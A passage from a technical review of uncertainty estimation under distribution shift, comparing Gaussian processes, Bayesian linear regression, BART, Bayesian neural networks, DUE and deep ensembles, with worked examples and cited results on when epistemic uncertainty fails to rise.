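What counts as far depends on the length scale. At a distance of 1, the variance is at its maximum if $\ell=0.3$ and only about a tenth of that if $\ell=3$. A length scale that suits one covariate can be much too short when there are many. If 25 covariates are independent and standard normal, the squared distance between two random patients averages 50. With $\ell=1$, the prior correlation between their outcomes is then about $e^{-25}$. Nearly every new patient, including those from the training population, would have the full prior variance, so the AUROC for detecting a shift would be close to 0.5.

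The formula also shows what happens when an experimenter removes a case from the training set. If the removed case is at $x_j$, the variance at $x$ rises by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}[f(x),f(x_j)]^2}{\mathrm{Var}[f(x_j)]+\sigma^2},$$

where the covariance and variance are those given the remaining cases. This is never negative, so with the kernel and noise variance fixed, leaving out a group cannot lower the uncertainty anywhere. The rise is largest for inputs whose outcomes the removed cases would have helped to predict.

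Neither formula contains the observed outcomes. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook on Gaussian processes, attribute this to a property of the normal distribution. When $\ell=1$, the variance at a distance of 1 is 0.64 whether the outcome at 0 is 1 or −50, although the mean prediction changes from 0.6 to −30. Researchers usually estimate the hyperparameters $\lambda$, $\ell$ and $\sigma$ from the training outcomes, so these outcomes do affect the variance indirectly. But once the hyperparameters are fixed, the variance depends only on where the inputs are, so it cannot reveal concept shift.

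### Bayesian linear regression

A Bayesian linear regression assumes that $f(x)=x^\top w$ and puts a prior on the weights $w$. If the weights are independent with prior variance $\tau^2$, and $X$ is the matrix of training inputs, the posterior variance of the prediction is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)\mid\mathcal D]=x^\top\Sigma x,\qquad \Sigma=\left(\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}+\frac{I}{\tau^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

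Doubling every entry of $x$ quadruples this variance. For a model with an intercept and one standardised covariate, $X^\top X$ is $n$ times the identity matrix. With 100 training cases and $\sigma^2=\tau^2=1$, the variance is

$$\frac{1+x^2}{101},$$

which is 0.01 at the average, 0.05 at two standard deviations and 1 at ten. It has no ceiling, so unlike a Gaussian process with a stationary kernel, it separates far inputs from very far ones. Again, the formula does not contain the outcomes.

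Now suppose that the training data never vary from zero in some direction, so that $Xu=0$ for a vector $u$ of length 1. Then

$$\Sigma^{-1}u=\frac{X^\top Xu}{\sigma^2}+\frac{u}{\tau^2}=\frac{u}{\tau^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad u^\top\Sigma u=\tau^2.$$

The training data contain no information about this direction, so it keeps its prior variance however many cases there are. For example, if we add marital status to the model above, with 0 for married and 1 for unmarried, and train only on children of married mothers, the variance for a child with an average covariate is 0.01 when the mother is married and 1.01 when she is not. This supports Jesson and colleagues' argument that including marital status would make the shift trivial to detect. The variance would rise even in simulations where marital status has no effect on the outcome.

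The size of the rise also depends on how the experimenter codes the covariate. If married is coded as 1 and unmarried as 0, the marital-status column is identical to the intercept column throughout training, so the data determine only the sum of the two weights. The prediction for an unmarried mother uses only the intercept, and its variance is about 0.50. This is half the variance under the previous coding, even though the information about the children is the same.

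A linear model can also become confident where it has no data. With a million training cases instead of 100, the variance at ten standard deviations falls from 1 to 0.0001, even if no training case is near that value. This confidence is justified only if the relation is linear. A Gaussian process with a stationary kernel does not have this problem. In the earlier example with $\ell=1$, replacing the single observation at 0 with a million would lower the variance at a distance of 1 only from 0.64 to 0.63.

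Some fast approximations of Gaussian processes are linear models whose inputs are a fixed number of random features. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) trained a network with such an output layer on data with a gap in the middle. The network's uncertainty in the gap was high with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was indistinguishable from its uncertainty where there were data.

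With other features, the uncertainty of a linear model can fall with distance. Take a single feature $e^{-x^2/2}$, whose weight has a prior variance of 1, and one observation at 0 with noise variance 0.01. The posterior variance is $0.0099\,e^{-x^2}$, which falls from 0.01 at the training point to 0.0002 at a distance of 2. Given the same observation, the Gaussian process with $\ell=1$ has a variance of 0.98 at that distance. The linear model's variance is small there because every function it can represent goes to zero away from the origin.

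### Trees that are flat outside the data

Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) add up the predictions of many small decision trees. Each tree divides the cases by thresholds on the covariates, such as "birth weight below 2 kg", and predicts a constant within each group, or leaf. A prior favors small trees: with the usual settings, the probability of splitting is 0.95 at the top of a tree, 0.24 one level down and 0.11 at the next. The fitting algorithm draws many sets of trees from the posterior, and the spread of their predictions gives the epistemic uncertainty.

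Wang, He and Hahn (2022) explain in *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* why this disagreement is too small outside the data. Standard software never places a threshold beyond the range of the training data. If the heaviest child in training weighed 2.5 kg, every tree puts children of 3 kg and 5 kg in the same leaf as a 2.5 kg child with otherwise identical covariates. Every set of trees then gives all three the same prediction, so the variance is also the same. With several covariates, BART in effect moves each out-of-range value back to the nearest training value. The resulting combination may still be unusual, so the variance can rise somewhat, but moving a value further out of range doesn't raise it any more.

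Wang, He and Hahn tested the consequences with XBART, a faster version of BART. They trained it on 200 cases with ten standard normal covariates and tested it on cases whose covariates had a standard deviation of 1.5. About half the test cases were outside the training range. They also tried a remedy that fits a Gaussian process in each leaf and uses it only for cases outside that leaf's range. The table gives averages over ten repetitions for intervals meant to contain 90 per cent of outcomes. The last column shows how much wider the intervals were, on average, for cases outside the range than for cases inside it.

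| True function | Method | Coverage inside | Coverage outside | Increase in width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Trees alone | 84% | 58% | 2% |
| Linear | With Gaussian processes | 88% | 82% | 18% |
| Root and sine of a squared distance | Trees alone | 83% | 30% | 2% |
| Root and sine of a squared distance | With Gaussian processes | 87% | 47% | 14% |
| Maximum of three covariates | Trees alone | 85% | 77% | 1% |
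| Maximum of three covariates | With Gaussian processes | 87% | 87% | 7% |

These intervals include the noise in the outcome, but the model gives every case the same noise variance, so the added width can only come from epistemic uncertainty. For the linear function, if the predictions are roughly normal, the widths imply that epistemic variance rose by about 0.1 with trees alone, while mean squared error rose by about 8.5. With Gaussian processes in the leaves, the variance rose by about 1.2 and the error by about 3.2. Adding the Gaussian processes therefore brings uncertainty closer to the error, but the 47 per cent coverage in the table shows that a rise can still be much too small.

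### Using BART to find units without overlap

In an earlier paper, Hill and Su (2013), in *Assessing lack of common support in causal inference using Bayesian nonparametrics*, had relied on BART's uncertainty to rise where overlap fails. They fit one BART model to both treatment groups, with the treatment as an input. Each unit $i$ then has two posterior standard deviations, $s_i^1$ for its expected outcome with treatment and $s_i^0$ without it. For a treated unit, the data contain the outcome with treatment, so a large $s_i^0$ suggests a lack of similar untreated units. Their "1 sd rule" discards a treated unit if

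$$s_i^0>\max_j s_j^1+\mathrm{sd}(s_j^1),$$

where $j$ runs over the treated units. Two alternative rules discard it if $(s_i^0/s_i^1)^2$ exceeds 2.706 or 3.841, cutoffs from a chi-squared distribution. If the largest $s_j^1$ is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 0.1, the 1 sd rule keeps a unit with $s_i^0=0.4$ and $s_i^1=0.2$. Both ratio rules discard it, because the squared ratio is 4.

Hill and Su first tried the rules on 120 simulated pupils, with pretest scores averaging 40 in the treated group and 20 in the untreated group. BART's intervals for the treatment effect grew much wider above a score of 40, where untreated pupils were scarce, but not wide enough. BART estimated the average effect on the treated pupils at 9.5, with a 95 per cent interval from 7.7 to 11.8, which missed the true value of 12.2. All three rules discarded the same 29 pupils. For the rest, the true average was 8.0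 and the estimate 8.2.

This rise is compatible with the flat predictions that Wang, He and Hahn describe. The training data include treated pupils with scores above 40, so BART can place thresholds there. Some sets of trees may apply the resulting steps to both groups and others only to the treated group, which would make their predictions for untreated pupils disagree. BART cannot place thresholds above the highest score in training. Its uncertainty may therefore rise where the two groups do not overlap, but not when a new population's scores lie above the range of both.

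The ratio rules can also fail under covariate shift. If a type of patient is missing from both treatment groups, both standard deviations may be large. With $s_i^0=s_i^1=2$, the ratio is 1 and neither ratio rule discards the patient. The 1 sd rule would, because its cutoff, 0.7 in the example above, comes from the training units.

Other comparisons found that BART's uncertainty responds more weakly to poor overlap. *Inference at the data's edge* (2024) compares BART with a Gaussian process on 1,000 random functions, with 500 cases each. BART's intervals had nearly the same width everywhere, and where overlap was poor they contained the true effect too rarely. The Gaussian process's intervals widened there and contained it more often than intended. *Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022), a review, reports the same contrast in a one-covariate example and attributes it mainly to BART's lack of smoothness.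 *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (2021), by Zhu, Mitra and Roy, reports a simulation in which uncertainty rose for all the Bayesian methods as overlap failed, but rose more for the Gaussian process than for Bayesian causal forests. BART's response appears to vary with the example. Hill and Su's example may have favoured BART, because the treated outcomes rose steeply where untreated pupils were scarce, which makes the trees more likely to split there.

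BART does have one advantage over a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, because its uncertainty depends on which covariates predict the outcome. Hill and Su simulated two covariates, one that affected only the treatment and another that affected only the outcome. They removed every untreated unit with a positive value of the first covariate. Overlap on that covariate is unnecessary because the covariate does not affect the outcome, but a common rule based on the propensity score still discarded 62 of the 112 treated units. The 1 sd rule discarded seven. In another example, both covariates affected the outcome, and untreated units were missing where both were positive. When Hill and Su tripled the strength of the interaction between the covariates, BART's uncertainty in that region rose sharply and the 1 sd rule discarded more units. The propensity rule discarded the same units as before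 because it does not use outcomes.

They then compared 12 ways of discarding units and estimating effects in 32 simulated scenarios. The 1 sd rule was the most reliable overall, though not the best in every scenario. They scored only estimates of the average effect among the remaining units, so the results do not show how well uncertainty ranks individual errors.

Hill and Su also applied the rules to real data on breastfeeding and children's test scores, where nobody knows the true effect. They estimated the effect for 1,832 children whose mothers had not breastfed, comparing them with 271 children breastfed for about nine months or more. For reading scores, the 1 sd rule discarded nobody, one ratio rule discarded 93 children and the other none, and the propensity rule discarded 168. Yet 30 of the children who were not breastfed had spent longer in hospital after birth than any breastfed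 child, so BART had to predict beyond the range of the breastfed group for them. Nobody can tell from these data whether keeping those 30 children was right, whichever rule is used.

### When the notion of distance is wrong

In all these models, the rise comes from the prior and from what the model treats as distant. The data can correct a poor choice only to the extent that the training range contains evidence against it. To illustrate this, Rasmussen and Williams generate data from a Gaussian process with a length scale of 1, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. They then fit the data with length scales of 0.3 and 3, letting the other two hyperparameters adjust. The last two columns below are calculated from their fitted values for a single training point.

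| Assumed length scale | Fitted prior variance | Fitted noise variance | Variance at the training point | Variance at a distance of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 1.17 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

With the short length scale, uncertainty already reaches its maximum at a moderate distance. With the long one, it barely rises, because the model attributes most of the function's variation to noise. Here the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training outcomes under each setting, was clearly highest for the correct length scale.

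A length scale and prior variance fitted to the training data may not suit inputs outside their range, because the function may vary faster there. In IHDP, when the weighted sum of covariates goes from −3 to −1, the untreated mean rises from 0.05 to 0.37, but from 1 to 3 it rises from 2.7 to 20. A Gaussian process trained on the flat part would tend to get a long length scale and a small prior variance. Its uncertainty would be too low on the steep part, where errors are largest.

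The choice of kernel matters even when the calculation is exact. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, found that kernels derived from common neural network designs gave uncertainties unsuited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. Making uncertainty rise everywhere can also make a model generalise worse. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) argues that prior knowledge that helps a model generalise can also lower its uncertainty on unfamiliar data. In linear regression, for example, assuming a linear relationship lets the model predict beyond the data but also makes it confident there.

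When a group is missing from training, the training data may provide no information about the length scale. Suppose that a Gaussian process has a separate length scale for marital status, coded 0 or 1, and every mother in training is married. That length scale then has no effect on the kernel values among training cases, or on the marginal likelihood. If a child matches the single training case in the earlier example in everything but the mother's marital status, the variance is 0.64 with a length scale of 1 for marital status and 0.02 with a length scale of 10, so whoever sets the length scale determines whether the model gives a warning.

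## Why a neural network's uncertainty may not rise

The variance formula for a Gaussian process with a stationary kernel guarantees that its uncertainty rises away from the data. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and their uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs depends on how they extrapolate, which input features they keep, and how researchers approximate the range of networks that fit the data. Fixing a problem with one of these factors often doesn't fix problems with the others.

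### Straight lines outside the data

Between layers, most networks apply the ReLU function, $\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. An input moved outward from the origin in a fixed direction eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the score of every class changes at a constant rate, so one class's lead over the others keeps growing.

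Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the network's confidence in one class approaches 1 as inputs move farther from the training data in almost every direction. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in the same region, which is very likely in a normally trained network. In a two-class problem where the scores differ by $2d$ at distance $d$, the confidence is 0.88 at distance 1 and 0.998 at distance 3.

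Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a network was 99.9 per cent confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. The enlarged values mostly lie outside the valid pixel range, and the theorem does not apply to inputs with a limited range. But when the researchers moved the values back into that range, the CIFAR-10 network was still over 95 per cent confident on 99.9 per cent of the noise images. Training the network to give low confidence on noise reduced this share to 3.4 per cent. A similar network for house numbers remained overconfident on half of the noise images despite the same training.

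The theorem is about the confidence of one network, not disagreement between networks. If every network in an ensemble is nearly certain, the aleatoric uncertainty is close to zero and the epistemic uncertainty is close to the entropy of the networks' predicted classes. With five networks, the epistemic uncertainty is therefore about 0.97 bits if they split three to two between two classes, but close to zero if they all predict the same class, however far the input is from the training data.

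Numerical outcomes are less of a problem. If network $m$ predicts $a_m+b_md$ at distance $d$, the variance of the predictions eventually grows with $d^2$ unless all the slopes $b_m$ are equal. But the variance may still grow more slowly than the error. In IHDP, the untreated mean is exponential, so the error of a linear extrapolation towards higher values eventually exceeds any such variance.

A partly Bayesian network can limit the confidence of a classifier. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the fixed weights of the last layer with a normal distribution over weights and leave the earlier layers unchanged. For two classes, the difference between the scores then has a mean $m$ and a variance $v$, and the confidence is approximately

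$$\sigma\left(\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Far from the data, $m$ grows in proportion to distance and $v$ with its square, so the fraction levels off and the confidence stays below 1, but the confidence need not fall to 0.5. A second paper by Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, adds a Gaussian process whose variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. The table gives an invented example with $m=2d$ and $v=d^2$, and its last column adds $0.1d^3$ to $v$.

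| Distance $d$ | Single network | Bayesian last layer | With the cubic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

Both remedies come with guarantees only for inputs very far from the training data. Most of the shifts described so far move a population by one or two standard deviations, and at that distance the columns of the table barely differ. A wider prior on the last-layer weights lowers confidence at smaller distances, but Kristiadi and colleagues warn that it also makes the network underconfident on familiar inputs.

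### Gaps that dropout and mean-field approximations miss

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. Computing the exact posterior is impractical for most networks, so researchers approximate it. MC dropout switches off random units at test time, repeats the prediction many times and uses the variance of the results as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own independent normal distribution and adjusts the means and variances to come close to the posterior. Foong, Burt and colleagues proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) that in simple networks neither method can represent high uncertainty in certain gaps between groups of data.

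The argument for dropout is short. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, and switch off hidden units but not inputs. If hidden unit $i$ receives the signal $a_i(x)$ and has a random output weight $w_i$, and $b$ is a constant term, the variance of the prediction is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_i\mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0,a_i(x))^2+\mathrm{Var}[b].$$

Each $a_i$ is linear in $x$, so each squared term is flat on one side and curves upward on the other. A sum of such terms is convex, so the variance between two points never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. If the variance is 0.01 at both edges of a gap, it is at most 0.01 everywhere inside.

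The theorem for mean-field distributions also assumes a single hidden layer of ReLU units, but it covers only some lines. It says that the variance at a point between two others is at most the sum of their variances, for example 0.02 if each is 0.01. The line must either pass through the origin or run parallel to one covariate's axis and cross that covariate's zero. The point between them must be nearer than both ends to the origin in the first case, and to the covariate's zero in the second. When covariates are standardised, zero is the average, so the second case describes a gap split that removes the middle of one covariate's range. Better training or a different prior cannot raise the variance above this limit, because the limit applies to every mean-field distribution.

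Foong and colleagues tested whether a network should be more uncertain in the gap between two clusters of data. They fitted networks using dropout and mean-field inference, then compared these approximations with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that comes close to the exact posterior, and with the Gaussian process that the network becomes when its hidden layer is infinitely wide. Both references gave much higher uncertainty in the gap than at the clusters. Dropout and mean-field inference were equally confident in both places, so the failure came from the approximations rather than the model.

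Neither limit holds for deeper networks. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, both methods can match any continuous mean and variance function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The result for dropout again assumes that no inputs are switched off. In their experiments, however, training did not find these solutions. The standard deviation between the clusters was often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. Even when they started the variational approximation from weights that gave the right uncertainty in the gap, further training removed that uncertainty, which suggests that the training objective is part of the cause.

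They then tested the practical consequences on the Naval dataset, which has 11,934 cases and 14 covariates. Each model started with five labelled cases and added 50 more, one at a time, always the one it was most uncertain about. If its uncertainty is useful, this should work better than adding cases at random. The table gives the root mean squared error, which would be about 1 for a model that always predicted the average. The Gaussian process is the infinitely wide version of a network with one hidden layer.

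| Method | Hidden layers | Cases chosen by uncertainty | Cases chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field | 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| MC dropout | 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Mean-field | 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| MC dropout | 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The shallow mean-field network selected too many cases far from the centre of the data and none from the clusters nearest the centre, as expected from a method that underestimates uncertainty there. The deeper networks avoided the worst failures but gained almost nothing from their uncertainty estimates.

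An experimenter who removes only one end of a covariate's range could miss this problem, because a convex variance can still rise beyond the data. MC dropout also has another weakness, which a different test would reveal. Foong and colleagues cite an observation by Osband and colleagues that duplicating the training data leaves dropout's predictions unchanged. In a linear model with a fixed dropout rate and regulariser, dropout's uncertainty does not shrink as the dataset grows. The experimenter can therefore use a control with more training data to check whether the estimate measures a lack of data.

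### Feature collapse and the DUE model

Distances between raw images are a poor measure of similarity, because moving an object slightly changes many pixels. Deep kernel learning therefore puts a Gaussian process on top of a neural network. The network turns each input $x$ into a list of features $f(x)$, and the kernel measures distances between features. The Gaussian process still becomes more uncertain on unfamiliar inputs, but only if the network gives them features far from those of the training data.

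Feature collapse occurs when a network maps different inputs to the same features. Suppose a network learns to predict a child's outcome from birth weight alone and discards the mother's age. A child of average birth weight whose mother is far older than any in the training data then has the same features as a training child of the same weight. Any layer that receives only these features gives the two children the same prediction and the same uncertainty. The hidden marital-status column in shifted IHDP has a similar effect, except that here the record contained the information and the network discarded it. The collapse is harmless if the mother's age is irrelevant, but the training data may not show whether it matters at ages outside their range.

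Van Amersfoort and colleagues explain why deep kernel learning encourages this. Training maximises the marginal likelihood, whose logarithm for outcomes $y$ is, apart from a constant,

$$-\tfrac12\log\left|K+\sigma^2I\right|-\tfrac12\,y^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,$$

where $K$ contains the kernel values between the features of the $N$ training cases. The second term measures the fit to the outcomes. Once training has found the best overall scale for the kernel and noise, this term always equals $-N/2$, so any further gain must come from making the determinant in the first term smaller. The determinant shrinks as the rows of $K$ become more alike, which happens when the network moves features together.

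With two training cases, a kernel variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the determinant of the covariance matrix is $1.01^2-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the kernel's correlation between the cases. The objective's first term, minus half the log of this determinant, rises from $-0.01$ when $\rho=0$ to $0.78$ when $\rho=0.9$ and $1.95$ when both cases have identical features. Deep kernel learning lets the network move the kernel's inputs, which are fixed in an ordinary Gaussian process. If nothing limits the network or the noise estimate, the objective can grow without bound.

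The proposed remedy, Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE), restricts how far the network can shrink or stretch distances. It uses residual layers, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input instead of replacing it. A technique called spectral normalisation limits how strongly $g$ responds to a change of input. If the correction changes by at most $c$ times the change in the input, the layer's output $h(x)=x+g(x)$ satisfies

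$$(1-c)\,\|x-x'\|\le\|h(x)-h(x')\|\le(1+c)\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The lower limit prevents two different inputs from getting the same features, and the upper limit keeps the features from changing abruptly. The Gaussian process on top uses inducing points, a small set of artificial cases that stand in for the full training set.

1. Compute the features of 1,000 random training cases. Use the centres of their clusters as the first inducing points and their average distance as the first length scale.
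2. For each batch of training cases, apply spectral normalisation to the network's weights.
3. Compute the features and the Gaussian process's predictions.
4. Adjust the network, the inducing points and the kernel together to increase a lower bound on the marginal likelihood.

Once trained, DUE needs one pass through the network per prediction, whereas an ensemble of five networks needs five. With ten inducing points, training on CIFAR-10 took about 3 per cent longer than training an ordinary network. For treatment effects, DUE takes the treatment as an extra input to the Gaussian process and measures uncertainty by the variance of the difference between the two predicted outcomes. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tested this version on shifted IHDP.

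They measured how well uncertainty separates CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers. SV-DKL and GPDNN are earlier forms of deep kernel learning, and they differ mainly in where they place the inducing points. DUE is essentially GPDNN with the constraint and simpler training. VGG-19 is a network without residual connections.

| Output layer | Network | Distance constraint | Accuracy | AUROC |
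|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | VGG-19 | no | 93.6% | 0.498 |
| GPDNN | VGG-19 | no | 93.7% | 0.876 |
| SV-DKL | Wide residual network | yes | 95.7% | 0.959 |
| DUE | Wide residual network | yes | 95.6% | 0.958 |
| Ordinary classifier | Wide residual network | no | 96.2% | 0.932 |
| Ensemble of five classifiers | Wide residual network | no | 96.6% | 0.967 |

In the first row, a model that classified 94 per cent of the photographs correctly did no better than chance at telling them from house numbers. The rise from 0.498 to 0.959 does not measure the effect of the constraint alone, since the network changed as well. An ordinary classifier on the wide residual network reached 0.932 with neither a Gaussian process nor a constraint, so much of the gain may come from the network. A fair test would compare deep kernel learning with and without the constraint on the same residual network. The scores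 also use the entropy of the averaged prediction, which mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks. With $c=0.95$, the value used for IHDP, one layer can shrink distances to 5 per cent of their original size, and three such layers can shrink them to about 0.01 per cent. For CIFAR-10, $c$ was 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The lower limit is then negative, so it places no limit on how much a layer can shrink distances. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty is not guaranteed to be correct, and that the steps that reduce an image's resolution do not preserve distances.

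A network that preserves distances between inputs also preserves irrelevant differences, so its uncertainty may rise under shifts that don't make its predictions less accurate.

### Random features and very large training sets

SNGP, a method similar to DUE, also limits how much the network can distort distances between inputs, but it replaces the exact Gaussian process with a linear model of random features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed in their gap experiment that such a model can lose its uncertainty in a gap in the training data as the training set grows.

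The cause is that the number of features stays fixed while the number of cases grows. Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector of random features, $\tau^2$ the prior variance of each weight and $\lambda$ the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$ over the training cases. This eigenvalue measures how much the data vary in the direction where they vary least. The epistemic variance at any input, familiar or not, satisfies

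$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)\mid\mathcal D]\le\frac{\|\phi(x)\|^2}{n\lambda/\sigma^2+1/\tau^2}.$$

Suppose $\|\phi(x)\|^2=\tau^2=1$, the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.01 and $\lambda$ is only 0.00001. With 1,000 cases, the variance can be as high as 0.5. With a million, it is at most 0.001 everywhere, including places with no data. By contrast, an exact Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, so there are always some directions that the data hardly cover.

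Adding features as the dataset grows can postpone the problem. DUE's inducing points avoid it because they approximate the data and leave the kernel unchanged. In the gap experiment, DUE's uncertainty was similar with 1,000 and a million points. A deep ensemble of ten networks was still uncertain in the gap with a million points, but its uncertainty did not return to any prior level.

### Exact inference and unused weights

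Poor approximations may cause some of these failures, but Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) show in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that replacing them with the exact posterior can make predictions worse.

Their simplest example is a "dead pixel". In MNIST, the pixels near the edge of the image are black, with a value of 0, in every training image. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, and a weight multiplied by 0 has no effect on any training prediction. The data therefore contain no information about the weight. If the prior treats it as independent of the other weights, its posterior is identical to its prior:

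$$p(w\mid\mathcal D)=p(w).$$

If noise then makes the pixel non-zero in a test image, each network sampled from the posterior multiplies it by a different random weight.

In Bayesian linear regression, a direction absent from the training data also keeps its prior variance, but its random weights average to zero and leave the mean prediction unchanged. In a ReLU network, the effects of these weights do not average to zero. Suppose a hidden unit receives a signal of 1 from the familiar pixels, and a dead pixel with a standard normal weight now has a value of 3. The unit's input is then normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 3. Because ReLU replaces negative values with zero, the unit's average output is 1.76 instead of 1, with a variance of 4.3. Thousands of such changes can alter the averaged prediction.

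Ordinary training finds a single set of weights and penalises large weights, so it moves an unused weight to zero. The trained network ignores the pixel and gives the same prediction with or without the noise. Izmailov and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 images distorted by pixelation, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for the Bayesian network. At the strongest pixelation, the Bayesian network classified 44 per cent of the images correctly and the ordinary network 69 per cent. On undistorted images, the Bayesian network was more accurate by over 5 percentage points.

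The same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant in training, even if no single input is. In convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every small patch of an image, the relevant sums are those within patches. To test this explanation, Izmailov and colleagues added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary most and along the 50 in which they vary least. The two kinds of network performed about equally well with noise along the high-variance directions, but noise along the low-variance directions hurt only the Bayesian network.

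Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy, but their lemma also implies that networks with different random weights on a newly active pixel will tend to disagree, so epistemic uncertainty can rise on the distorted images. But averaging the networks causes part of the error. A single network that ignored those pixels would often have been right, so deferring the uncertain images would send a person cases that a simpler model could handle.

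Deep ensembles avoid the loss of accuracy because each member is an ordinary network whose training sets the unused weights near zero. For the same reason, a dead pixel does not make the members' predictions differ. Izmailov and colleagues report that without a penalty on large weights, unused weights stay at their random starting values. Members with different starting values could then make different predictions. Whether an ensemble's uncertainty rises can therefore depend on this penalty, even though the penalty's effect on the unused weights does not change any training prediction.

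Which behaviour is better depends on whether the unused input affects the outcome. Suppose a network receives marital status, coded 0 for married, and trains only on children of married mothers. That column is zero in every training example, like a dead pixel. Ignoring it is right in the simulations where its coefficient is zero and wrong in the others, but the training data look the same in both cases.

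Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives the first layer's weights little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. The prior improved accuracy on most distortions and made Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles, although an ordinary network still did better on images with altered contrast. But it should also reduce disagreement in those directions, so it is a poor choice for someone who wants a warning when inputs leave the training range.

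### The prior over functions

D'Angelo and Henning give a more general reason why exact inference need not produce a rise in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. If a model has only two possible functions, $g$ and $h$, that differ at every input, then once the data show that $g$ is correct, no uncertainty remains, even at inputs far from the data. Epistemic uncertainty can rise only where the prior includes several functions that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. A neural network can represent many functions, but its design and the prior on its weights determine the prior probability of each.

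For infinitely wide networks, the prior over functions is a Gaussian process with a computable kernel. With ReLU units, the prior variance grows with the square of the input's distance from the origin, whereas under a squared exponential kernel it is constant. An unfamiliar input near the origin therefore starts with a low variance. D'Angelo and Henning also found that the covariance between two inputs did not behave like a measure of distance. Finite networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had similar uncertainty to the infinite ones.

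When an infinitely wide ReLU network was applied to pairs of handwritten digits, exact inference gave much higher uncertainty for a familiar test digit than for a picture of clothing. In another example, the same network fitted the data well under two different priors on its weights, but its uncertainty away from the data differed greatly between them.

Networks with cosine units have a kernel close to the squared exponential one, and in low-dimensional examples their uncertainty does rise with distance from the data. However, when the true function has a known structure, this kernel is less accurate than one that encodes that structure. On periodic data, a Gaussian process with a periodic kernel had an average squared error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 with a squared exponential kernel. The periodic model was also confident far outside the data.

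D'Angelo and Henning suggest searching for inputs with low uncertainty and checking whether they resemble the training data. This requires no shifted dataset and doesn't limit the test to a few chosen unfamiliar inputs. With a model trained on patient records, the search might find confident predictions for patients who could not exist.

### Agreement in ensembles and large models

Deep ensembles avoid several of these problems, but nothing in their training requires the members to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. In an experiment by Aldomà and colleagues, five networks were not systematically more uncertain about house numbers than about photographs. At a given level of aleatoric uncertainty, average epistemic uncertainty unexpectedly fell as the share of house numbers in the test set rose. Aldomà and colleagues also point out that the mutual information among $M$ networks cannot exceed $\log_2M$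 bits, which is 2.3 bits for five networks. Once the members disagree completely, a more severe shift cannot raise the estimate.

Larger networks may make agreement more common. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that the epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian networks collapsed when the model was large, and sometimes when there was little training data. One would expect more uncertainty in both cases, because a more flexible model or a smaller dataset leaves more functions that fit the data.

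Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers a possible explanation based on averaging. If the predictions of independently trained networks have variance $V$, the averages of groups of $M$ networks have variance $V/M$. With $V=5$ and $M=64$, this is about 0.08. The networks inside each group disagree as much as before, but this disagreement isn't visible in the group averages. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may act like such a group, because its later layers average over many units that have learned partly different things.

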